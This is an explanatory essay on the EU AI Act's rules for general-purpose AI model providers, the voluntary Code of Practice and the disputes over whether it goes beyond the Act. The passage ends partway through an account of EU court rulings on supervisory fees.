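# Legal uncertainty and overreach: the arguments over the EU AI Act's rules for frontier model developers

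## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the documents that explain them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a European Union regulation that sets rules for AI supplied or used in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly, without national laws to carry it out, and it covers companies based elsewhere if they supply the EU market. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks competently and be built into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name.

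Those duties fill only a few pages, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a group of outside experts have written much more material to explain them, most importantly a voluntary code of practice. Meta, some other companies and several trade groups object that this material goes beyond the Act and leaves developers unsure what the law requires. Defenders answer that such broad duties would be unworkable without the detail. The dispute depends on what each document can oblige a company to do.

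### Why the rules came late and stayed short

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It was modelled on EU product-safety law and sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, banning a few uses and placing heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and credit scoring. A model that can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit this scheme.

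OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the AI Act was already well into the legislative process. The following month the member states' governments, acting through the Council, agreed a position that included general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for what it called foundation models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models themselves and argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 put the duties into law, reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models, and left the methods of compliance to documents that others would write later.

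Haste and politics explain part of the brevity, but the state of the technology explains more. Nobody had a settled method for measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a statute that prescribed particular tests would have been out of date within months. EU product law handles this problem by having legislators state the result they want and European standards bodies write the technical detail in harmonised standards. Those standards take years to write, so Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice, which providers may rely on until a standard appears.

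### Two tiers of duties

Chapter V covers classification (Articles 51 and 52), the duties of all providers (Articles 53 and 54), the additional duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) and the codes of practice (Article 56). Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows what changed.

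Article 53(1) requires every provider to draw up technical documentation of its model, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also supply separate information to "downstream" companies that want to build the model into their own products. This information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for recognising when rightsholders have reserved their works from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

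Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemptions do not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

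Systemic risk, as the European Commission explains it in its questions and answers on these rules, arises from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It concerns effects on the EU market through a model's reach, or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes such capabilities when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55(1) adds four duties:

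- (a) to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- (c) to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
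- (d) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These four points run to about 120 words in the official English text. They do not specify which attackers the security must withstand, how many days make a delay undue, or how much risk may remain after mitigation. Companies have to look for these answers in the documents that explain the rules.

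### The layers and their legal weight

| Document | Who writes it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and annexes of the Act | Parliament and Council | Binding |
| Recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles | Parliament and Council | Guide interpretation but create no duty by themselves |
| Template for the training-data summary | AI Office | Article 53(1)(d) obliges providers to follow it |
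| Guidelines of July 2025 | Commission | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising | Voluntary; a way to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standards, still to come | European standards bodies | Voluntary; following one creates a presumption of compliance |

Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents of the two sets of documentation. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend both annexes by delegated act, which can supplement or change non-essential parts of a law. An implementing act is a weaker instrument that only lets the Commission ensure a law is carried out uniformly. The Code and the Guidelines are neither delegated nor implementing acts.

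The Guidelines explain which models count as general-purpose AI models, which company is the provider, and what placing a model on the market means. The Commission concedes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may therefore disagree with the Guidelines, but it should expect the supervisor to act on the Commission's reading until a court rules otherwise.

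The Code deals with how providers carry out their obligations. Its chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers, while its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists one commitment on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security, each divided into more detailed measures. One of the Code's stated objectives is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, with the proviso that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

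In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. According to Recital 41, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and confer no presumption of conformity. (The recital cites Article 54(2), on representatives, as a basis for relying on codes, evidently a mistake for Article 55(2).) The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and must publish the result.

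Article 55(1)(b) obliges a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify who within the company should do it. Commitment 8 of the Code fills this gap by committing signatories to define responsibilities, allocate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest", and supplies a detailed checklist. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. Critics can fairly point out that the Code, which was meant to explain the Act, still needed clarification more than a year after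 it appeared, though compliance officers may welcome the checklist.

### How the Code came about

In Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters say the AI Office chose the Code's chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. One working group handled transparency and copyright, and three handled safety and security. According to the Commission's announcement, which Portugal's trade agency repeats in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

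The code went through rounds of feedback, with drafts appearing in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Article 56(9) required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The drafters missed that date, and the final version came out on 10 July, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission issued the Guidelines on 18 July and the template for training summaries on 24 July.

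The duties began to apply on 2 August, nine days after the complete set of explanations became available. This was short notice for a provider preparing a release that summer, even though the third draft had been public since March and fines were still a year away.

### When the duties apply

Under Article 113, Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, which empowers the Commission to fine providers of these models, has applied only since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The 2026 amendments did not change either date.

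The Commission promised that, for the year in between, the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately, and would work with them towards full compliance. That year is over, and the Commission now enforces all the duties.

Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, gives the same date in its post-amendment edition. "Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, so a model's deadline depends on the date of that first release.

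The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, largely because the harmonised standards were late. Providers of general-purpose models also lack harmonised standards, but they got no postponement. They have the Code instead, so it matters more than a voluntary document usually would.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. Four are large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM. Six are known mainly for their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other eleven are ServiceNow, WRITER, Fastweb, Almawave, LINAGORA, Pleias, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26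 companies were among the first to sign. The list has since shrunk, but the four large technology companies have all stayed on it.

The Code's safety and security chapter matters to only a handful of its signatories, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach. The signatures of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI matter most for that chapter because those companies make the strongest public models.

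xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has signed the safety and security chapter alone. The Commission allows such partial signatures, but a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of using it to demonstrate compliance. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta is not on the list of signatories. It announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures beyond the scope of the Act (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers of openly released models, are not on the list either.

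A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the Act. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission has said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code.

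## What developers and trade groups object to

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained in a short statement why the company refused to sign the Code. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes him as saying that the Code introduces "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan added that this overreach would "throttle" frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that want to build on them. He did not name any of the measures, so readers cannot check the statement against the Act. Other companies and trade groups made similar complaints, and some were more specific.

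### Objections to the final Code

The most detailed public criticism of the final text is CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement published on 10 July 2025, the same day as the Code. CCIA Europe is the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. It accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures, but still called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and gave external evaluations as its example. It thought the copyright chapter had become worse, and listed three measures there as "outside the Act's remit": a mechanism for handling complaints, rules aimed at search engines, and a vaguely described way of creating new opt-outs, which let rightsholders refuse the use of their works.

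CCIA Europe also complained that the Commission had not yet published its Guidelines, which came out eight days later. Its claim that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories" is still more relevant. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. CCIA Europe can be right only if the Code demands noticeably more than the Act does, because a company gives up very little by signing a code that accurately explains its existing duties.

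Google announced on 30 July 2025, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that it would sign despite reservations. It said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had, but it remained worried about "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google raised these worries about the Act and the Code together, without saying which applied to which. Departing from copyright law is also different from exceeding the AI Act, since the EU's copyright rules are in other legislation.

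A day later, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company called the copyright provisions a clear "over-reach" and said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI accepted the chapter that CCIA Europe considered too prescriptive. Companies evidently disagree about where the Code goes too far, although all three critics objected to its treatment of copyright.

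Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, was milder. It saw the final Code as a chance to create legal certainty and said the text had become simpler and closer to the wording of the Act. It still wanted changes to testing duties that it called very extensive but vaguely worded.

### Objections to earlier drafts

Much of the harshest criticism dates from before July 2025 and concerns texts that no longer apply. In December 2024, CCIA Europe (2024) warned that the second draft could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process. It said the drafters had revived ideas that legislators had explicitly rejected, including mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers.

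*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes the same charge in more detail. The paper names no author, but according to its register entry, Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), the company sent it to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025. It was one of six papers that Google Germany filed under that entry.

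Under the heading "Scope Creep", Google objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments, unworkable opt-outs and unclear duties to check acquired datasets. Under "Excessive Demands", it objected to exact parameter counts (roughly, the number of weights), disclosures about training infrastructure and energy use, and six-monthly reports that it said would keep essential staff from their main work. It proposed alternatives, such as size bands instead of exact counts and a "reasonable efforts" standard for opt-outs and dataset checks.

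The paper is good evidence of what Google wanted changed in the second draft, but poor evidence against the Code it signed five months later, after two further rounds of drafting. The paper's criticisms apply to the final Code only where the measures they address survived. In July, CCIA Europe repeated a version of the paper's complaint about outside assessment.

Twelve digital associations called the third draft, of March 2025, an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and thought its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI considered the draft both too costly and inadequate as guidance (*Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). In May, EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, published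 a joint industry statement that listed as concerns third-party involvement in risk assessments, complex notification and reporting, some copyright measures and an unclear effect on downstream providers.

### Calls for delay and pressure from Washington

A week before the final Code appeared, European business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" that would postpone the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports that the request came from 46 top executives, at companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. Their reason, quoted in Out-Law News, was that the duties on models were about to begin while the "much anticipated code of practice has yet to be released".

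Kaplan cited the concerns of European businesses in Meta's statement two weeks later. But those executives had complained about complex regulation and the lack of a code before the final text was published, so they could not have been judging that text. Mistral later signed the code.

The Commission immediately refused a pause. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 4 July that there was "no grace period" and "no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Lobbyists again sought a pause covering general-purpose models during the 2026 negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, but did not get one.

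In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, saying they should not adopt the third draft of the Code as it stood, as Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* quotes the letter's phrase "excessively burdensome". The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) describes the Code as a rulebook that would "compel" developers to follow stricter standards, although signing is voluntary. The following month, an AI Office official said American companies' attitude to the Code seemed unchanged, according to Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*. The letter is therefore evidence of diplomatic pressure, but is little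 help in judging whether any particular measure exceeds the Act.

| Date | Critic | Text addressed | Measures named |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | CCIA Europe | Second draft | Third-party assessment, treatment by company size |
| February 2025 | Google Germany | Second draft | Several, on copyright, assessment and disclosure |
| March 2025 | BDI | Third draft | Reporting in general |
| April 2025 | US mission to the EU | Third draft | None in the press reports |
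| May 2025 | EuroISPA and others | Third draft | Third-party involvement, reporting, copyright |
| 3 July 2025 | 46 European executives | The Act and its deadlines | None |
| 10 July 2025 | CCIA Europe | Final Code | External evaluations and three copyright measures |
| 10 July 2025 | Bitkom | Final Code | Testing duties in general |
| 18 July 2025 | Meta | Final Code | None |
| 30 July 2025 | Google | The Act and final Code | None, only areas of concern |
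| 31 July 2025 | xAI | The Act and final Code | The copyright provisions as a whole |

### Company positions in 2026

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would join a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of AI output. PPC Land (2026) points out that a company can accept this code and reject the 2025 Code for general-purpose models without contradiction. In its announcement, Meta warned about "additional regulatory complexity for providers" but did not mention its earlier refusal. Its decision to join suggests that it does not object in principle to voluntary codes under the AI Act, and so must object to the contents of the 2025 Code. Meta has not itemised those objections in either statement.

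The question became more pressing in October, when Meta released Muse Wonder, a model that it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, and says that this choice determines the company's duties under the Act. The choice probably matters less than that, because a model this capable has very likely passed the computing threshold, and the heavier duties would then apply with or without open weights if Meta places it on the EU market.

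Google signed the labelling code too. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) presents this as building on the company's 2025 signature, and PPC Land reports that Google again warned about complexity. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work follows the general-purpose Code.

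### Three separate claims

Industry statements tend to combine three claims. In two sentences on copyright, CCIA Europe called the new measures disproportionate, outside the Act's remit and a source of legal uncertainty. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Overreach is a legal claim, so a critic has to show that the duty set out in a measure appears in none of the Act's articles. The legislative record can help, particularly if Parliament and the Council considered the same idea and dropped it, as CCIA Europe says they did with mandatory third-party assessment. The legal scholar Martin Ebers has made this argument at greater length than any of the companies.

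The claim of uncertainty is that a careful reader cannot work out what the rules require. Good evidence for this would be competent lawyers reaching different answers on the same provision, or similar companies complying in incompatible ways. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 offers some support. It interprets the Code's measures on risk responsibilities as lawyers interpret a statute, through wording, context and purpose, and then applies principles such as proportionality and *effet utile*, the rule that a provision should have practical effect. However, the report covers only one of the Code's twelve commitments.

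The objection that the Code is too burdensome concerns money, staff time and delayed releases. The relevant measure is the burden the Code adds beyond what the Act would require anyway and what the provider would do for its own reasons. A total compliance budget cannot show that added burden.

These objections also have different remedies. A measure that exceeds the Act should be removed from the Code or labelled as optional good practice. An unclear measure needs explanation, which usually means more text. If a measure is clear and lawful but too expensive, the complaint may be about the Act itself, which only legislators can change.

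### Specification or addition

The claim of overreach depends on whether a measure is a *specification*, which tells a provider how to perform a duty already in the Act, or an *addition*, which makes a demand with no basis in the Act's articles. To test a measure, a reader finds the article it is supposed to implement and asks whether following the measure is a way of performing the duty stated there.

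It is sometimes easy to tell whether a rule specifies an existing duty or adds a new one. Article 55(1)(c) obliges providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so a deadline in days specifies that duty, even if the deadline is too strict. Requiring providers to get the AI Office's permission before each release would add a duty, because Chapter V has no licensing requirement.

Google Germany criticized the second draft of the code of practice for demanding parameter counts and energy figures, but those demands came from the Act itself. Annex XI lists the number of parameters and the known or estimated energy consumption among the contents of the technical documentation. Google could still reasonably argue about how precise the figures should be and who should see them.

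External evaluation is harder to classify. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who must carry them out. A requirement to use outside testers can be read as a way to make the evaluation reliable or as a new obligation to open the model to third parties. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is so broad that a drafter can present many requirements as specifications of it. Deciding whether a requirement specifies an existing duty or adds a new one therefore also requires considering the Act's purpose, its drafting history and the principle of proportionality.

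### Can the Code be both too detailed and too vague?

Adding detail to the Code tells companies more about what the supervisor expects, but it also gives critics more measures to call excessive. Cutting detail to answer the charge of overreach therefore leaves companies less certain. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted, for example, that the drafters of the final Code had cut detail on what belongs in a systemic risk framework and put more weight on general principles, and concluded that "for now there is a lack of clarity". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained instead that providers had "obtained important concessions".

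Industry's answer is that detail is welcome if it stays within the text of the Act. EuroISPA and its co-signatories asked for a final draft that was simpler, less prescriptive and "in line with the AI Act", and said that a code without these changes would risk creating legal uncertainty. A less prescriptive code could also be clearer, because a measure can be both vague and outside the Act, as CCIA Europe alleges of the new opt-out processes, and deleting such a measure would fix both problems.

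The answer "stay within the text" works less well for the safety duties. Where an article sets only a broad goal, the text does not settle how much detail is allowed, so the two sides still disagree about whether a given measure specifies the duty or adds to it. Companies also have not consistently asked for more exact rules. Google Germany proposed a "reasonable efforts" standard for opt-outs and dataset checks, which would be less demanding than a fixed procedure but also less certain, because a company could not be sure its efforts were reasonable until the AI Office or a court agreed. Companies may sensibly prefer that flexibility, but this preference weakens their complaint about uncertainty, especially now that the Commission can fine a provider that guesses wrong.

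## Whether a voluntary code can add to the law

A provider that thinks the Code goes beyond the Act can refuse to sign it, as Meta did. That option answers the charge of overreach only if refusing carries no legal penalty and no great practical disadvantage. Whether it carries a legal penalty depends on Article 53(4), which covers all providers, and Article 55(2), which repeats its rules for models with systemic risk.

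### Three routes to compliance

Both provisions allow providers to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with their duties until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

| Route | What the provider gains | Position in December 2026 |
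|---|---|---|
| Follow the Code | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Available since August 2025 |
| Follow a harmonised standard | A presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | No standard yet |
| Use other means | Freedom of method, but the provider must show that the means are adequate | Available to any provider |

The Act does not explain what makes other means of compliance adequate. The Guidelines suggest that a provider could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also say that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Meta, which rejected the Code, may therefore have to explain each difference between its measures and the Code's.

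But a gap is not an infringement. A provider can answer that it assessed and mitigated systemic risks in another way, or that a particular measure was unnecessary for its model. Similarly, a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has broken a commitment, but the Commission can fine it only on grounds set out in the Act. Commitments under a code can, however, affect the size of the fine.

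### The Commission found the Code adequate but never approved it

Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes. The office may invite providers to help draw them up, while civil society groups, academics, independent experts and others "may support the process". The office and the AI Board must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, sets clear objectives and contains measures proportionate to the risks. Paragraph 6 originally provided for two separate decisions on a finished code.

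In an assessment of adequacy, the AI Office and the Board judged whether the code covered the duties and published the result. The Commission could also approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it "a general validity within the Union". Approval required the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft and can block it.

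The Act does not define general validity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, described two possible meanings. General validity could make a code binding on every provider, much as German labour law lets the state extend a collective agreement to employers that never signed it. Or it could only determine where in the EU the code is valid, as with codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities enforce.

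The article called both readings defensible but leaned towards the binding one. It argued that otherwise some providers might stay out of the Code because they expected the AI Office to check signatories first. But the binding reading fits poorly with Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which both allow providers that "do not adhere to an approved code of practice" to comply by other means.

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published its adequacy assessment, which found that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board reached the same conclusion, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that both found the Code to be an "adequate voluntary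 tool". Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, had expected the Commission to then give the Code general validity through an implementing act. The Commission adopted no such act, and since 27 July 2026 it has had no power to do so. The *Article 56* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site for the Act, prints the repealed sentence together with the new text, so readers can easily miss the change.

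After the amendment, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although no approval procedure remains. The Commission's own documents were inconsistent about this in 2025. Its questions and answers linked the Code's effect to an implementing act, while the Guidelines linked it to the adequacy assessment. If "approved" meant approved by an implementing act, every signatory would still have to prove compliance by alternative means, and signing would be pointless. Recital 41 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus supports the more sensible reading, that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which is also the only reading that now gives the word "approved" any practical effect.

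The Commission could still issue binding detail under Article 56(9). If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt "common rules" for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, again by implementing act. It would first have to reverse its favourable finding on the present Code. A reversal is possible because the amended paragraph 6 requires regular monitoring, but lawyers could dispute whether a later review lets the Commission use a power that the legislators evidently wrote for summer 2025.

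### Following the Code creates no presumption of conformity

A presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the supervisor, who must accept that a company following the standard complies with the law unless the supervisor can show otherwise. Without a presumption, the supervisor weighs the company's use of the standard along with the other evidence.

According to two early commentaries, following the Code would create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Martin Ebers wrote in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Code would have this effect, "similar to harmonized standards", once the Commission adopted it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* assumed the same of a code that the AI Office had judged adequate.

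The wording of the Act counts against the view that following a code creates a presumption of conformity. Ebers cites the second sentence of Article 53(4) and its counterpart in Article 55(2), but these grant the presumption only for harmonised standards. The sentence on codes only allows providers to rely on them to demonstrate compliance. Since the legislators dealt with both instruments together and gave the presumption only to standards, they presumably intended the difference.

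The Code's statement that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance also suggests that adherence creates no presumption of compliance. The statement would not settle the matter alone, since a presumption that the supervisor can rebut is not conclusive either. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* told clients that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Recital 41 of the Omnibus removed any remaining doubt by ruling out a presumption for codes.

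The difference may be small in day-to-day supervision. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so a signatory that follows it has little reason to expect trouble. But that promise is an enforcement policy, which the Commission can revise, whereas a presumption of conformity would bind it by law. Industry can fairly complain that a signatory takes on ten detailed safety commitments and gets weaker protection than a harmonised standard would give.

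### Ebers's constitutional argument

In an article published on 8 April 2025, Ebers objected that the third draft of the code was redefining the Act it was meant to clarify, through a process that bypassed the legislators. He did not claim that the draft's requirements were unreasonable.

Private bodies write harmonised standards, but the Court of Justice treats them as "part of EU law" because of their legal effects. Ebers expected the Court to treat the Code the same way, since providers would follow it in practice and the Commission would use it to interpret and enforce the duties. If so, the drafting and content of the Code would have to respect the rule of law, which Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists among the EU's founding values.

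Ebers found the drafting process deficient. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how European standards bodies work, but the Code's drafters had only the brief terms of Article 56 to guide them. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part on a very short timetable, and most of the chairs lacked legal training or experience of technical standards. He also objected that the process lacked meaningful participation by standardisation experts, input from the European Parliament and oversight by member states.

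Ebers named measures in the draft Code that he could not find in the Act, chiefly external evaluation of models and some copyright duties. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), an implementing act, unlike a delegated act, may not supplement or amend a law. Ebers assumed that the Code would take effect only through an implementing act, and concluded that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the draft unchanged.

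His prediction about the Code's status is plausible. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law, partly because the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored its development. The AI Office likewise launched the Code, selected the chairs and organised the consultation, and the Commission then assessed the result. The comparison is weaker because the Code carries no presumption of conformity, but it still holds. Being part of EU law would mainly allow EU courts to interpret the Code and review whether it complies with higher law. It would not make the Code binding, since harmonised standards are also voluntary.

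The procedural criticism is partly right. Ebers overstated Parliament's absence, since the drafters consulted its working group on the Act. Seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission about the third draft, objecting that assessing and mitigating some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They thought the draft demanded too little, which shows how hard it is to treat the legislators as having a single intention. Still, Parliament had no vote on the text, and the member states had only an advisory role until the AI Board assessed the final version.

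Other features of the process support Ebers more strongly. European standards bodies work by consensus, but the Code's chairs could adopt wording that most participants opposed, and there was no formal vote. The chairs also signed confidentiality declarations that run until July 2030, so they cannot fully explain to a provider why a disputed measure survived four rounds of comment. With a statute, a provider could often find that explanation in the legislative record.

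The constitutional argument is moot because the Commission never adopted the implementing act. If it had, the outcome would have depended on the individual measures. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a European job-seekers' network, the Court of Justice allowed an implementing act to add detail that is necessary or appropriate for carrying out a law, as long as it does not supplement or amend the law. That test is close to the distinction between specifying what the law requires and adding to it, and external evaluation would again have been the hard case.

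The Commission issued an adequacy opinion instead of an implementing act. The opinion binds nobody, so it cannot exceed implementing powers in the way Ebers feared. For critics, the drawback is that it required no vote by a committee of member states and is harder to challenge in court.

### The reply that codes are legitimate co-regulation

Defenders of codes regard them as co-regulation, in which public authorities set the goals and work out the methods with industry and others. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* traces how the EU came to accept this approach, from a 2016 code on illegal hate speech and a 2018 code on disinformation to the codes now formally recognised in the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Parliament and the Council chose the same approach in Article 56, knowing that they were leaving detail to others.

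That reply justifies having a code but gives weaker support for any particular measure in it, because legislators who let a code set out how to comply have not necessarily let it decide what to require.

Gil Gasiola (2025) made a more practical case in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, six days after the Code's final version appeared. He thought the Code could clarify duties that suffered from "considerable vagueness", and might serve as a regulatory benchmark even if some providers refused to sign. He thought its success depended on whether it reduced compliance work and provided legal certainty. So far it has provided some certainty, because signatories know what the AI Office will look for, but they have no guarantee that doing it is enough. Critics worry about the Code becoming a benchmark because it would then influence companies that never agreed to it.

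*The AI Act’s GPAI Code* goes further and argues that a code can go beyond the Act's requirements. It says codes serve to translate legal duties into technical detail, develop good practice, and let companies volunteer for more than the law demands. On this view, an addition is legitimate if it is truly optional, so the article separates the choice to sign a code from the choice to accept extra commitments inside it. It proposes a "firewall" so that falling short on an extra commitment would not trigger enforcement, or a safe harbour for companies that try in good faith.

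The idea is sensible, but official statements about the final Code do not fit it. According to a description that Paul, Weiss quoted in July 2025, the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". That purpose leaves no room for additions, even optional ones. The Commission's policy of checking whether signatories follow the Code is also nearly the opposite of a firewall. If a measure does add to the law, its defenders cannot easily argue that signatories volunteered for it, because signatories were officially told that they were taking on nothing new.

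### The rulings on supervisory fees

In September 2025, two judgments under the Digital Services Act (DSA) showed how strictly EU judges can review the Commission's choice of legal act. Under the DSA, very large platforms pay an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. Article 43 requires the Commission to lay down the "detailed methodology" in a delegated act and then set each company's fee in an implementing act.

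The Commission's March 2023 delegated regulation listed possible sources for the user numbers but gave no method for calculating them. The method appeared only in an annex to the November 2023 decisions that fixed the fees, and it relied on data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. Meta and TikTok each sued.

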